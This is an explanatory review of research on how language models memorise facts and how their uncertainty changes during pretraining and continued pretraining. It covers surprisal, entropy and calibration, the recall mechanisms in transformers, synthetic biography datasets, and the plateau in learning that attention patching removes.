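# How memorised facts and model uncertainty change during continued pretraining: evidence from synthetic knowledge and mechanistic interpretability

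## What does it mean for a language model to memorise a fact, or to be uncertain about it?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability and "Tokyo" a very low one. The model computes these probabilities using its parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers set during training. Anything it retains from training is stored in these parameters, not in a separate list of facts. If the model completes the sentence correctly, its parameters have values that make "Paris" likely. Researchers who study memorised facts ask how the parameters come to encode a fact, how long they continue to encode it, and whether the model's probabilities indicate when they do not.

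Training sets the model's parameters. The training program takes a passage, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Pretraining does this on a very large and general collection of text. Continued pretraining, which many papers call "continual pre-training", trains a pretrained model in the same way on new text, such as a year of news or a body of medical papers. Fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained model, but uses a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as questions with their answers. During training, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of all the parameters at one moment. By asking each checkpoint the same questions, they can see when the model learned a fact and when it lost it.

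No study appears to have followed memorised facts, uncertainty and internal mechanisms together through continued pretraining at several model sizes. The evidence comes from separate experiments on different models and data, so comparisons between them need care.

### Facts, and two ways of memorising them

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (Ana Ruiz, birth city, Lima) for an invented person. Some papers, including *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025), call the attribute the object. A set of triples makes a knowledge graph, a network in which entities such as people and places are the points and relations are the links. For example, Ana Ruiz links to Lima, and Lima links to Peru. Different sentences can state the same triple, as do "Ana Ruiz was born in Lima", "Lima is the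 birthplace of Ana Ruiz" and a Spanish translation of either.

A model can therefore memorise the sentence without memorising the fact. Verbatim memorisation means reproducing a training text in its original wording; factual memorisation means storing the fact so that the model can recall it in wordings that it never saw with that fact. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, draw the line with Paris: to know that Paris is the capital of France is one thing, to remember the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" another. (They reserve the word "memorization" for the sentence and call the rest "knowledge", a usage that a reader of this literature has to watch for.)

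A model can recite a text and still fail to answer questions about the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that a model might complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly but fail on "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" They pretrained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned the models on questions about half of those people, and asked about the other half. When each biography had appeared in only one wording, the models could recite the text, but their accuracy on the questions could be close to zero. A test in the original wording would not have detected this failure, so a test of factual memorisation has to use wording the model has not seen for that fact.

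### Surprisal, entropy and calibration

Suppose a researcher gives a model the words "Ana Ruiz was born in" and measures the probability it assigns to "Lima". The surprisal of that answer is −log₂ p(answer), measured in bits. An answer with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, one with probability ½ has 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1000 has about 10 bits. Surprisal is a technical term and, as Katz (2026) notes in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, does not imply that the model feels surprise. When an answer spans several tokens, their probabilities multiply, so their surprisals add. The average surprisal over a body of text is the "log loss" that pretraining minimises.

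Predictive entropy, unlike surprisal, can be computed without knowing the right answer. Its formula is H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over all possible answers. This is the average surprisal we would expect if answers occurred as often as the model's probabilities imply. Entropy is the basic measure of a model's uncertainty, and it is higher when the probability is spread over many answers than when it is concentrated on one. A made-up case with only four possible cities shows how entropy and surprisal can diverge.

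| State of the model | Lima (correct) | Quito | Bogotá | La Paz | Entropy | Surprisal of "Lima" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored about Ana Ruiz | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Fact stored | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Confident error | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 bits | 6.64 bits |

The correct model and the confidently mistaken one have the same entropy, because entropy is calculated only from the probabilities, regardless of which answer is true. Low entropy means only that the model has concentrated its probability on one or a few answers.

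High entropy over tokens can also occur when a model is certain of the answer. The model may split its probability between "Paris" and "PARIS", or between the word with and without a leading space, and Katz warns that naive comparisons of probabilities then mislead. Researchers therefore have to specify whether they are measuring entropy over tokens or over answers.

The wording of a reply also reveals little about the probabilities behind it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a test from May 2025 in which its authors asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. Each date looks definite on its own, but the disagreement among them suggests that the probability was spread thinly over many dates.

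A model's confidence can be trusted to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model's answers are correct. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) uses the usual comparison with a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes a common measure of calibration, the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so a single answer about Ana Ruiz cannot be called calibrated or miscalibrated.

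A model can also be perfectly calibrated without having memorised anything about any individual. For example, a model that has learned only that 30 per cent of the people in its training data come from Lima might give "Lima" a probability of 0.3 for every person. That answer would be correct for 30 per cent of them, which matches the model's confidence. Many experiments with invented people use such a model's average surprisal as the no-knowledge baseline.

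Comparing a model's entropy with its surprisal can test its calibration. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) defines a model as calibrated when the entropy of the text it generates equals its average surprisal on human text. The model is overconfident if its entropy is lower than that surprisal, and underconfident if it is higher. Likewise, a model is overconfident about facts if its average surprisal on the right answers is well above its average entropy. The bottom row of the table is an extreme case.

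### The parts of a transformer

Almost all of this research concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A text enters as a row of tokens, each at its own position, and the model turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The running vector at one position, as it changes from layer to layer, is that position's residual stream. Each layer adds to it:

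new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads produce the attention output and are the only components that carry information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes weights over only that position and the earlier ones, then brings transformed copies of the information at those positions to the current one in proportion to the weights. Researchers say that the current position "attends to" the others. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

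The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers treat the layer as a key-value memory, in which the first matrix responds to particular patterns in the vector, such as the trace of a name, and the second writes the associated content back into the stream. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares the stream to a panel of sliders that heads and MLP layers push up and down, with one slider for each property a token may have.

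After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position in the prompt into probabilities for the next token. Information the parameters hold about Ana Ruiz can therefore affect the answer only if it moves from the position of her name to that last position.

### How a fact reaches the answer

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's computation from its parameters and its activations, the numbers it produces while it runs. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) contrasts it with behavioural analysis, which treats the model as a black box and studies only inputs and outputs. The central mechanistic study of factual recall is *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). They gave GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and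 GPT-J (6 billion) about 1,200 prompts each that the model completed correctly, then disabled parts of the computation to see how this affected recall.

In the prompt "Ana Ruiz was born in the city of", a model might split the name into "Ana", "Ru" and "iz". The vector at "iz" initially represents only that fragment. Attention heads in the earliest layers then add information from the other two pieces, so that the vector represents the whole name. This has to happen at "iz" because it is the only position in the name that can attend to all the others.

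MLP layers at the same position then add what the model has stored about the person, including birth city but also employer, university and other attributes learned in training. Geva and colleagues checked this by converting the vector at the last name token into scores over the vocabulary and taking the 50 highest-scoring items. In the upper layers, close to half of these were words found in Wikipedia paragraphs connected with the subject, such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark" for Iron Man. Switching off a run of ten early MLP layers in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention over a similar run cut it by less than 30 per cent.

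Meanwhile the words "was born in the city of" have passed the relation to the last position. Attention heads in the upper layers now use it to extract the birth city, rather than the employer, from the vector at "iz". When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the remaining words had the most effect in earlier layers, lowering the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, which is consistent with the relation arriving before the attribute is extracted. Attention also has to select the right attribute, which ranked only around 1,000th on average among the tokens that the name's vector favoured at the moment of transfer. An attention layer moved it to the top for 68 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts.

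Papers divide the route into different steps, but the sequence is the same. Geva and colleagues start from the enriched name and count the movement of the relation as a separate step. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the steps in earlier work as consolidating the name, enriching it and querying it.

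The broad layout holds fairly well beyond the two older models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two sites, early layers at the name and middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt, in every text-only language model it tested. The division of labour between MLP and attention layers is less certain. Choe and colleagues compared 17 models and found that in the Qwen family early attention layers contributed more to recall than MLP layers did. Even in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found that for about 30 per cent of successful extractions an attention head's own parameters linked the subject to the attribute, so MLP layers are not the only store. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, describe a later consensus that recall combines the added contributions of several mechanisms, at the subject, the relation and the last token.

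Hochman and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for a set of layers that could process a name well enough for the model to give the attribute. Removing any layer from the set had to lose the answer. A typical fact needed several layers, not always adjacent, and for about 80 per cent of facts they also found a different, deeper set that worked. They call the idea that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading", but concede that the deeper set may play no part when the model runs normally. Current evidence for the route from name to answer is much stronger than the evidence that a fact is stored in any single place.

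### Why researchers invent facts

All of these studies looked at finished models, and mostly at facts that the models got right. They cannot show when the route formed, or what remains of it once a model has lost a fact. To find out, a researcher needs a history of each fact in training, which is not available for a model trained on the web. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that when such a model gives Lincoln's birthplace, it may have extracted the fact from a biography, or it may have memorised the answer to the same question in its training data. Filtering out the question would not rule out the second possibility, because versions of it in French or with bad grammar could remain in the data.

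Ana Ruiz has no such past. The researcher decides how often she appears and in what words, and holds some wordings back for the test. Zucchet and colleagues add that no fact in this type of biography follows from another, so a model cannot reach a correct answer by reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li's data has one deliberate exception, the city where a person works, which depends on the employer. With attributes drawn at random, a model that reliably gives the right city for each person must have learned it from the training text about that person. Interpretability researchers can then look for what that text changed inside the network.

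Experiments with synthetic biographies are less realistic than ordinary pretraining. The biographies consist of a handful of attributes in stock sentences, and the models are often tiny. The standard model in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments has 44 million parameters, while the Llama model above has 8 billion. They justify using small models by citing earlier evidence that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts much as large ones do. That evidence is about how models recall facts, so it is weaker support for applying quantitative results to large models, such as how many times a model must see a fact to memorise it.

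## How are synthetic facts built and followed through training?

Most experiments with invented people use biographies derived from one dataset, bioS, which Allen-Zhu and Li assembled from lists of attributes and sentence patterns. For each of 100,000 people, they drew a name from pools of 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 last names, discarding duplicates so that every name was unique. They then drew a birth date, a birth city from a list of 200, a university from 300, a major from 100 and an employer from 263. They made each draw independently, with every value on a list equally likely, so knowing a person's university doesn't help predict her employer. The sixth attribute, the work city, is the location of the employer's headquarters.

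To turn this table into text, they prepared about 50 sentence templates for each attribute, such as "was born on" and "came into this world on" for birth dates. A program picks a template for each attribute, fills in the person's details, and joins the six sentences into a biography of about 73 tokens. In the basic version, each person has one biography, the sentences always come in the same order, and the full name appears only in the first sentence, with a pronoun in the other five.

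### Varied wording and the extraction of facts

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design from scratch on these biographies. They fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, then tested it on questions about the other half, counting only exact matches as correct. They repeated the experiment with different versions of the biographies, using the same model and training settings.

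| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Accuracy on people left out of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, each in new wording, standard order | 41% |
| Five, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, in new wording and different orders | 96.6% |

More than half of the 9.7 per cent comes from one attribute, the birth date, which the model gave correctly for 33 per cent of people. The birth date is also the only attribute that directly follows the name in the standard order, which may explain the difference. By the time the model has to predict an employer, it has read a birth date, a city, a university and a major, and in a corpus with one biography per person, that whole string always precedes the same employer. The model can therefore learn to predict the employer from the string without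 connecting the employer to the name, but a question supplies only the name. When the order and wording vary, the name is the only reliable clue. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes of the network's internal vectors support this account.

They also tested two simpler explanations. The model might have been too small or trained too little, but a model with 682 million parameters trained on each biography 1,350 times did no better. Fine-tuning might also have damaged the facts stored in the model, but accuracy barely rose when they used a method that freezes the pretrained parameters and trains only a small addition to them.

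Two further results show that each fact does not need its own paraphrases. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half the people into pretraining, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 per cent, even with one biography per person. In another experiment, they added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities alone. Accuracy on the people with only one biography rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent, although their biographies had not changed. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. The model seems to learn from the varied biographies to attach facts to names, and then to do the same for other people whose biographies have a similar form.

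### A separate set of test sentences for each person

Fine-tuning a model on questions is a slow way to follow learning, because the researcher has to repeat it at every checkpoint. Zucchet and colleagues changed the biographies to measure recall directly from the model's next-token predictions. In every template, the person's name and the relation come before the attribute, as in "Ana Ruiz is a native of Lima". A model that has memorised the fact can predict "Lima" from the words before it, so the probability it gives "Lima" measures its recall.

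Zucchet and colleagues prepared 25 templates for each attribute so that they could test each fact in wording the model had not seen with it. They randomly chose 20 templates for training separately for each person and kept the other five for testing. "Is a native of" might be in a test sentence for Ana Ruiz and in training sentences for thousands of others. Since the model has often seen the phrase in training, unfamiliar wording would not explain a failure on Ana Ruiz. If the same five templates had been held out for everyone, a failure could have meant either that the model had not learned the fact or that the wording was unfamiliar.

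They also generated a new biography each time a person appeared in training, with newly chosen templates in a new order and the full name in each sentence. Twenty templates for each of six attributes, in any order, give 20⁶ × 720, or about 46 billion possible biographies per person, so the same one is very unlikely to appear twice. The model learned less well when they removed the shuffling or sharply cut the number of templates, which is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's result. They also removed the link between employer and work city, because a model could otherwise infer the city from an employer named earlier in the biography.

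Their main measure is the attribute loss, which is the sum of the surprisals of all the tokens in an attribute, averaged over attributes and people. They also report attribute accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the model predicts every token in it. Measures that look only at the first token take less compute but can overstate what the model knows. In bioS the first token of a birth date is the month, which a model can guess correctly one time in twelve, while the full date has 67,200 possible values. Several university names begin with "University of California", so a correct first token does not distinguish Berkeley from Irvine.

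### The no-knowledge baseline and bits learned

An attribute loss of 6 bits means little until we know what a model could achieve without knowing anything about individuals. Suppose that a fraction p(a) of people have attribute a, and that a model gives the same probabilities q(a) for everyone, because it cannot tell one person from another. Its average surprisal is

−Σ p(a) log₂ q(a) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

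where H(p) is the entropy of the attributes in the population and D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true proportions. The divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two match. The best such a model can do is therefore H(p), which Zucchet and colleagues use as the no-knowledge baseline. An average surprisal below this value is possible only if the model's predictions depend on who the person is.

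When N values are equally likely, the baseline is log₂ N. For the 300 universities in bioS it is log₂ 300 = 8.23 bits. Bits learned are the difference between the baseline and the model's surprisal:

bits learned = baseline − surprisal of the right answer

Suppose three models must name Ana Ruiz's university from 300 options. The first spreads its probability evenly over all 300. The second gives the right university 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other 299. The third gives 0.9 to a wrong university and divides the rest in the same way.

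| Model | Probability of the right university | Surprisal | Predictive entropy | Bits learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the person | 0.0033 | 8.23 bits | 8.23 bits | 0 |
| Confident and right | 0.9 | 0.15 bits | 1.29 bits | 8.08 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.00033 | 11.55 bits | 1.29 bits | −3.32 |

The two confident models have the same entropy, as in the earlier example with four cities. Here it is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 11.55 = 1.29 bits. But the number of bits learned is high for one model and negative for the other.

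Negative values like the one in the last row also lower averages. If a model is confident and right about half the people and spreads its probability evenly for the rest, it has learned about 4.0 bits per person on average. If it is instead confident and wrong about the second half, the average drops to 2.4 bits, although it has memorised just as many universities. Average bits learned therefore depend on both how much a model has memorised and how confident its wrong answers are, which is a reason to report accuracy alongside the loss.

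The same calculation gives 16.0 bits for a bioS birth date, 7.6 for a birth city, 6.6 for a major and 8.0 for an employer. Including the university, the total is about 46.6 bits per person. The work city adds nothing because the employer determines it. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give values in nats instead of bits (8.23 bits equal 5.70 nats).

Invented facts also make it easier to measure entropy over whole answers rather than tokens. The researcher has the complete list of 300 universities, so a program can compute the probability of each full name, rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and calculate the entropy from them.

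### Adding invented facts to a pretrained model

Allen-Zhu and Li started with untrained models, as did Zucchet and colleagues. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, adapted the method to continued pretraining. They further trained four pretrained models of 124 million to 1.3 billion parameters on biographies of 50,000 people. Each person has five attributes, and a program writes the biographies from 50 templates per attribute, with the sentences in random order.

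The synthetic dataset contains one celebrity for every four invented people. The celebrities have real names taken from Wikipedia but invented attributes, while the other people have invented names and attributes. The comparison is meant to show whether a model learns a fact more easily when the person already appeared in its earlier training data. However, a pretrained model may already have learned a celebrity's real birth date, which the invented date then contradicts. Any difference between the groups therefore reflects both the familiarity of the name and the effect of conflicting information.

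Ou and colleagues also varied how often people appear, since real text mentions a few people often and most people rarely. The number of biographies per person follows an exponential distribution from 1 to 27, with an average of 2.7 and a total of 133,408 biographies. The smallest model trained on this corpus for 25 epochs, so it had 25 exposures to a person with one biography and 675 to a person with 27.

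These exposures also differ in variety. If the program draws templates separately for each biography, as the description suggests, the person with one biography appears 25 times in identical words, while the person with 27 biographies appears in many wordings and orders. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments show that variety can matter a lot when the number of repetitions is high. Poor recall of rare people in this corpus could come from too few exposures, too little variety, or both. Generating a new biography at every exposure, as Zucchet and colleagues do, would separate these two causes.

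Starting from a pretrained model also changes how to read the loss. Before training on the new biographies, the model may give some probability to universities outside the list of 300 used in them, or to words that are not universities at all, so its surprisal might start at, say, 12 bits. A fall from 12 to 8.23 bits would show that it had learned the list and the answer format, but nothing about any person. The count of bits learned should therefore start from the no-knowledge baseline of 8.23 bits rather than from the model's loss before training.

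### Facts that connect to other facts

As a knowledge graph, a corpus of independent biographies is a set of unconnected stars, each with a person such as Ana Ruiz at the centre and that person's attributes around them. No biography mentions another person in the data, and no sentence gives a fact about a university or a city. Two people may have gone to the same university, but its name is only a label. Such a corpus therefore cannot be used to test whether a model that learns one fact can infer a second, or whether a new fact disturbs related older ones.

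Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, built an early corpus with linked facts. They trained BERT, a model that fills gaps using the text on both sides, on triples made of artificial codes instead of words. In some of their corpora the triples obeyed a rule, such as symmetry, where if A is related to B, B is related to A in the same way. They withheld 10 per cent of the facts that followed from a rule and tested whether BERT could supply them. BERT supplied the symmetric facts with 98 per cent precision, but almost never succeeded when the answer required combining two facts.

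A further check showed that the 98 per cent came from BERT learning to reverse every relation. Half of the relations in the corpus were not symmetric, and BERT reversed those too, in close to 100 per cent of cases. When Kassner and colleagues added relations whose training facts showed that they were not symmetric, BERT still treated 85 per cent of the test facts for those relations as symmetric. A corpus with linked facts therefore needs cases where the rule does not apply, or a model that overuses the rule will appear to understand it.

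In the same study, Kassner and colleagues ran an early version of the frequency experiment. They generated 800,000 random facts and put each into the corpus between 1 and 100 times. A small BERT learned the frequent facts but not the rare ones. In another corpus, they gave groups of entities shared attributes, just as most birds can fly, and added exceptions. The model memorised facts that fitted the group's pattern more easily than the exceptions. So when facts in a corpus are related, how hard a fact is to learn depends on more than the number of exposures. In biographies with independent attributes, no fact makes another easier to learn in this way.

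In *A Controlled Study for Memorization and Emergence of Relational Semantics in LLMs*, a March 2026 conference paper that was not peer reviewed, Zhu, Liu and colleagues used sentences instead of codes. They generated small graphs of invented people connected by relations such as father and son, husband and wife, or friend, and gave some of the people jobs. For the training graphs, the corpus states each relation in both directions. For 500 further graphs, it states each relation in only one direction, so the model might read that A is the father of B but never that B is the son of A. They then asked the model for the missing direction.

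In favourable settings the models answered more than 95 per cent of these questions correctly, but with 200,000 training graphs accuracy fell below 5 per cent. As the number of graphs grew, the models became much better at a related task, in which the prompt states that one unfamiliar person is the father of another and the model completes the reverse. They had evidently learned how the relation works from the larger corpus. They may have failed the original questions because they could no longer recall the original facts about the 500 graphs, which made up a shrinking part of the training data. A wrong answer about an inferred fact is hard to interpret unless the researcher also tests the fact it was inferred from, as Zhu and colleagues did with a separate set of questions.

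Another approach is to build facts from the links in an existing knowledge graph. SNOMED, a systematic medical vocabulary, can supply both single triples and longer sequences that imitate more complex relations. Because its facts are real, it suits models trained from scratch better than pretrained models, which may already have been trained on the same facts.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, avoided this difficulty by changing the names. For their dataset, FICO, they sampled 500 concrete concepts, such as "dog", and 500 abstract ones, such as "love", from two existing collections. Each concept gets a fictional name but keeps its real relations from ConceptNet, a large graph of common-sense knowledge, so the model might read that something with an unfamiliar name has four legs and can run. The training set has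 3,075 triples, each in 30 sentences. The test uses a separate pool of templates that the model never sees in training, whereas Zucchet and colleagues test each person with templates that the model has seen used for other people.

Realistic relations make it harder to tell what the model has memorised. If a pretrained model learns that an unknown word names something that barks and has four legs, it can guess that the thing is an animal. It may then do well on facts it learned only weakly or not at all. No simple formula such as log₂ N gives the baseline, because it depends on the concept's other facts and on what the model already knew. One could estimate the baseline by leaving some of a concept's facts out of training and testing the model on those. Yao and colleagues mainly measure the rise in the right answer's logit, the raw score that is converted into a probability. A logit can rise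 without any gain in probability if the scores of competing answers rise equally, so calculating the bits learned requires the log probabilities, which they also report.

### From templates to documents

Template sentences are also much simpler than ordinary text. Allen-Zhu and Li made a more natural dataset, bioR, by asking the language model Llama to write a biography of about 50 words from the six facts about each person. They kept only biographies that contained all six facts. When they pretrained on one such biography per person, the model again could not answer the questions, and adding celebrities again raised accuracy, from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent. The main result therefore does not depend on template sentences.

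Llama also added details that were not in the table of facts. In one biography, it wrote that a fictional woman was a vice-president and had a husband and three children. Such details make the text more realistic, but the researcher's only record of them is the text itself, and they may help the model being trained to identify the person.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) moved further from templates in *FictionalQA*, a dataset of synthetic documents that resemble web pages and describe fictional events, with questions and answers about those events. They designed it to study the memorisation of facts and of exact word sequences side by side, and report that realistic fictional data is difficult to build well. Researchers can use such documents to test whether findings from biographies hold for facts spread through longer text, but they lose the exact baseline that comes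 from drawing every attribute from a known list.

### What to measure at each checkpoint

A researcher can follow facts through training by running three tests on every checkpoint. The first uses sentences the model has seen about people in the training data. The second uses new sentences about the same people. The third uses sentences about people who never appear in training, with names and attributes drawn from the same lists. The made-up results below, in bits of surprisal for the university question, show why all three tests are necessary.

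| Seen people, seen wording | Seen people, new wording | Unseen people | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 | The model has learned the list of universities but nothing about individuals |
| 0.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 | It has memorised the text but cannot recall the fact in other words |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.2 | It has memorised the facts and remains uncertain about strangers |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 11.5 | It has memorised the facts but also makes confident guesses about strangers |

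The second test distinguishes the second row from the third, and the third test distinguishes the last two rows. The last distinction matters because the training data contains no information about where a stranger studied, so the model should ideally spread its probability evenly. Zucchet and colleagues found that real models depart from this as they begin to learn facts. Recording entropy and accuracy alongside surprisal in each test shows whether a high loss comes from uncertainty or from confident error. In continued pretraining, the researcher also needs to test a set of previously learned facts before the new training starts, to measure what the model has lost at later checkpoints.

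Templates limit what these tests can show. Each biography states every attribute of the person explicitly, in its own sentence, and Zucchet and colleagues' version always puts the attribute after the full name. Ordinary text may imply a fact, scatter it over several paragraphs, or attach it to "the mayor" instead of a name. It also includes different people who share a name and sources that contradict each other. An invented person's employer also never changes, so the standard biographies cannot show how a model handles a fact that was true last year and is false now.

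Uniform and independent attributes leave out the regularities that make real facts guessable. Suppose that half of the population went to one large university and the rest were spread evenly over the other 299. The baseline would fall from 8.23 to 5.11 bits. A researcher who still used log₂ 300 as the baseline would credit the model with about 3.1 bits per person for knowing only that one university is popular. Real attributes also depend on each other and on names. For example, someone born in Lima is more likely to have studied in Peru. A model can use such patterns to answer correctly and fairly confidently about a person it has never encountered, so low surprisal is weaker evidence of memorisation for real facts than for facts about Ana Ruiz.

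## How does a model come to recall facts during training?

Zucchet and colleagues used their biographies and the no-knowledge baseline to track models from random starting parameters until they could recall individual facts. Their standard run trains an 8-layer transformer, with 44 million parameters outside its token embeddings, on biographies of 64,000 invented people. It lasts 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, or about two million biographies in total, so each person appears about 32 times.

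### Three phases of learning

In a very short first phase, the model learns the overall distribution of values for each attribute. After "Ana Ruiz received their education in", it spreads its probability over the 200 universities on the list. The attribute loss falls to the no-knowledge baseline, which is about 9.8 bits per attribute for the lists in this version of the dataset.

The loss then stalls at that level, and accuracy stays near zero although the same people keep appearing in the training data. In the third phase, the loss drops below the baseline and accuracy rises, as the model begins to make different predictions for different people.

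When Zucchet and colleagues increased the population from 4,000 to 256,000 people, the stall lengthened almost in proportion. Each training step contains 128 biographies whatever the population, so doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears. The model therefore leaves the stall after roughly the same number of exposures per person, whatever the population size. The three phases also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of 163 and 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network without attention. The length of the stall depended more on the data than on model size, though the largest model was only nine times the size of the smallest.

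In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) derived a similar sequence mathematically for a single simplified attention head that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the answer. They proved that when subjects greatly outnumber relations, the head passes through a stage in which its prediction depends only on the relation. Asked for the capital of France, it would spread its probability over all capitals. In a small run with four relations and eight possible answers to each, the loss started at log₂ 32 = 5 bits, the level of a guess among all the answers. It then levelled off at log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the level of a guess among the eight answers for the relation, before falling to zero. Nichani and colleagues call this plateau a "hallucination" stage because an answer drawn from those probabilities is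 plausible and usually wrong, though the head isn't confident in any one answer.

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) attributes the order to frequency. Template words such as "was born in" appear in thousands of people's biographies, so training updates the model's associations for them far more often than those for a name such as "Ana Ruiz". By the time of the stall, the associations for template words have settled, while those for names have barely changed from their starting values.

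Learning from ordinary text looks less orderly. In the pretraining runs of *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing knowledge from training data into models, the models gained facts in the first 20,000 steps, then kept gaining and losing them, and learned the largest share in the last 20,000. Real facts vary widely in frequency, so any stalls in learning them would end at different times and might not show up in the average. The timing is still partly predictable. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) used corpus statistics on single tokens, pairs and triples, measured before training, to forecast when models of three sizes would acquire new facts. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of a little under two in training steps. The same study compared Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. The number of facts they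 had acquired differed by a median of only about 2 out of 300 when the models had equal loss on unseen text, and by about three times as much when they had trained for the same number of steps.

### Attention patching

During the stall, no change in the model is visible in the loss. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the model was building the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the position where it predicts the answer, and that it could hardly store facts until those patterns had formed.

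Their argument depends on how training assigns errors to parameters. Suppose the model has read "Ana Ruiz is a native of" and gives "Lima" too little probability. Training traces the error backwards through the connections that produced the prediction. An attention head computes

output = Σ αⱼvⱼ

where vⱼ is the information from position j and αⱼ is the weight on that position. A small change in vⱼ changes the output only in proportion to αⱼ. If the last position gives the name 2 per cent of its attention, only 2 per cent of the error signal in that head flows back to the name. The rest goes to "is a native of" and other words that cannot identify the person. The MLP layers that could store Ana Ruiz's birth city at her name therefore receive a weak and noisy signal. Once attention selects the name, the error reaches them directly.

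If this is right, a new model that borrows good attention patterns should learn without a stall. Zucchet and colleagues tested the prediction with a method they call attention patching:

1. Train a reference model and save checkpoints from before, during and after the stall.
2. Start a second model from the initial parameters that the reference model had.
3. Pass every training biography through both a chosen checkpoint and the second model. In each layer, replace the second model's attention weights with those of the checkpoint.
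4. Train only the second model, leaving the checkpoint frozen, and measure how quickly the attribute loss falls.

The second model did not stall when it used patterns from after the reference model's stall. Patterns from later checkpoints generally worked better than those from earlier ones, and most of the improvement came from checkpoints saved during the stall. So the reference model was changing in a useful way while its loss was flat.

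The exceptions were patterns from steps 500 and 1,000, which worked worse than those of an untrained model. At that point the model has just learned to predict attributes from the relation, and it attends more to the template words than to the name. Zucchet and colleagues measured how much attention reaches the name when the model predicts the first token of an attribute. It was low at the end of the first phase and rose throughout the stall.

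Patching replaces all the attention patterns at once, so it does not show which ones matter. The measurements of attention to names suggest a route from name to answer, but they are correlational and do not show what information the attention heads move along it. Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) found the same bottleneck in a different kind of task. A one-layer transformer trained to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence also stalled for a long time and then suddenly improved. When they gave a new model the trained model's attention weights and embeddings and trained the rest from scratch, the stall disappeared. Supplying the trained model's MLP layer or its embeddings instead did not remove the stall. Multiplying the attention on the relevant positions by 10 during training shortened the stall, and multiplying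 it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. The task involves no facts about individuals, so slow learning of attention seems to be a general cause of such stalls.

### Too few exposures, or slow optimisation?

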